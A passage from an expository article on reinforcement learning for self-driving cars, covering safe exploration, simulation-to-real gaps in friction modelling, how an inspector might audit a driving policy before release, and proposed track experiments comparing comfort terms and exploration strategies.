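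The guarantee depends on someone supplying a safe policy at the start. This may be easy for slow vehicles. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) reports no violations for a simulated car whose fallback is to stop. But a stationary car is a hazard on a motorway, and a car already sliding towards the outside of a bend may have no safe action left.

The best evidence from a full-size vehicle comes from *Simulation Priors for Rapid Adaptation in Model-Based RL for Autonomous Racing* (Remonda, Xi and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model of the car on simulated driving, then corrected it with data from a real racing car on an oval track. Their planner avoids actions for which the model's predictions are uncertain. With 11 minutes of real data to start from, the car succeeded in three of eight drives. With 44 minutes, it succeeded in all eight, and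 its best time was 49.6 seconds, compared with 52.5 for a conventional controller. Across the four stages, 10 of the 32 drives failed. When the researchers left out the simulated data, the car drove so erratically that they stopped the test.

The study used one track and one surface, with no other vehicles. Traffic is harder to explore safely. In *SAFER* (2026), a planner that learns a model of its surroundings still crashed in 31.4% of simulated drives designed to be dangerous.

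### What simulation gets wrong

Simulation avoids these crashes, but the agent learns the simulator's limitations, as the Tartu agents did before their designers added friction. *What Matters for Simulation to Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (2026) describes a real racing car that overshoots its goal because the simulator models drifting poorly. After 20 real trials, the car stops faster and more accurately.

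A designer can guard against such errors by preparing the agent for the worst case, but the car then loses speed. With the Tartu simulator's range of friction, a car that must never slide has to take the 20-metre bend at 42 km/h, the limit on the most slippery surface. On the grippiest surface, this adds 0.7 seconds to a bend the car could take in 2 seconds. Real friction measurements would narrow the range and recover some of that time.

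Remonda and colleagues also tested whether varying the car's grip, mass, engine torque and resistance to turning in a simple vehicle model could replace better data. Agents trained only on this model drove 3.4 miles between failures in a more detailed simulator. Adding detailed data from a different track raised this to 13.3 miles. Random variation helps only if the simulator models the relevant physics.

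For some robots, pessimistic training in simulation may be enough. *SPiDR* (2025) reports that policies trained entirely in simulation met their safety constraints when first used on two real robots. For cars near the limit of grip, it looks more promising to train the general skill in simulation and then correct the speed during a short, supervised period on the real vehicle. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) also estimates friction during the drive, though its designers had not yet tried it on a real car.

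### Inspecting a car before release

An outcome reward is the easiest to read, since "progress minus crashes" fits on one line, but an inspector can learn very little from it about how the car will drive. She would also need to examine the simulator, including its range of friction and how often pedestrians step out. She can work out on paper what driving a written comfort term favours, as in the audit of published rewards. If the signal was learned from people, she needs to know who they were and, for takeovers, why they intervened.

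The designer must also test the policy in every case, because an agent may not have learned the behaviour that gets the most reward. Testing for rare events takes a very long time. To show with 95% confidence that a car matches the human rate of police-reported crashes cited in the Gigaflow paper, a company would need about 2.5 million kilometres without such a crash, and would have to start again after a major update.

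Limits set outside the policy are easier to check. When Rothenhäusler and colleagues removed harsh actions from the agent's choices, the comfort limit held regardless of what the agent had learned. Likewise, an inspector can examine the safe policy and the budget in Wendl and colleagues' method separately from the part that explores.

Vamplew and colleagues add that separate objectives help after something has gone wrong. With one merged reward, the only available explanation is that the agent's action had the highest expected return. If the agent estimates time, risk and comfort separately, investigators can see how much risk it accepted to save, say, four seconds, and the company can change that trade-off. This works only if the estimates were accurate.

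### Experiments that would settle the disagreements

To find out how much smoothness agents can learn through exploration, researchers could train them with and without a comfort term in the reward and vary the grip independently. All the agents would need controls that allow harsh driving, and a simulator with realistic tyres and steering delays. Physics predicts the following top speeds on the centre line of the 20-metre bend.

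| Reward | Dry road, μ = 0.9 | Wet road, μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No comfort term | 48 km/h | 36 km/h |
| Comfort term that holds lateral acceleration to 3 m/s² | 28 km/h | 28 km/h |

If an agent's speed changes with the grip, it has learned the road's limit; otherwise, the comfort term is setting its speed. Passengers would then ride with each agent on a real track without knowing which was which. If they rated the agents without a comfort term just as highly at equal journey times, exploration would have supplied all the smoothness they wanted. Gigaflow's test with 200 sets of reward weights suggests that it would not, but its controls already limited jerk, and no passengers took part.

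A further comparison would test human reactions as a learning signal. Two groups of passengers with different tastes in driving would ride on the same roads, and a separate agent would learn from each group's ratings. The two agents should come to drive differently, while agents that learn only from takeovers probably would not.

Resolving the dispute over whether exploration is worth the risk requires tests with real cars on a surface that changes without warning, such as a track with one wet bend. One car would use a speed limit calculated from measured grip, another a policy trained only in simulation, and a third would continue to explore within a set limit on risk. Researchers would record how often each car left its lane, how fast it was going at the time, and how many seconds it lost in the bends. Exploration on the road would be justified if the third car soon lost less time than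 the others and left its lane no more often, including while it was still learning.
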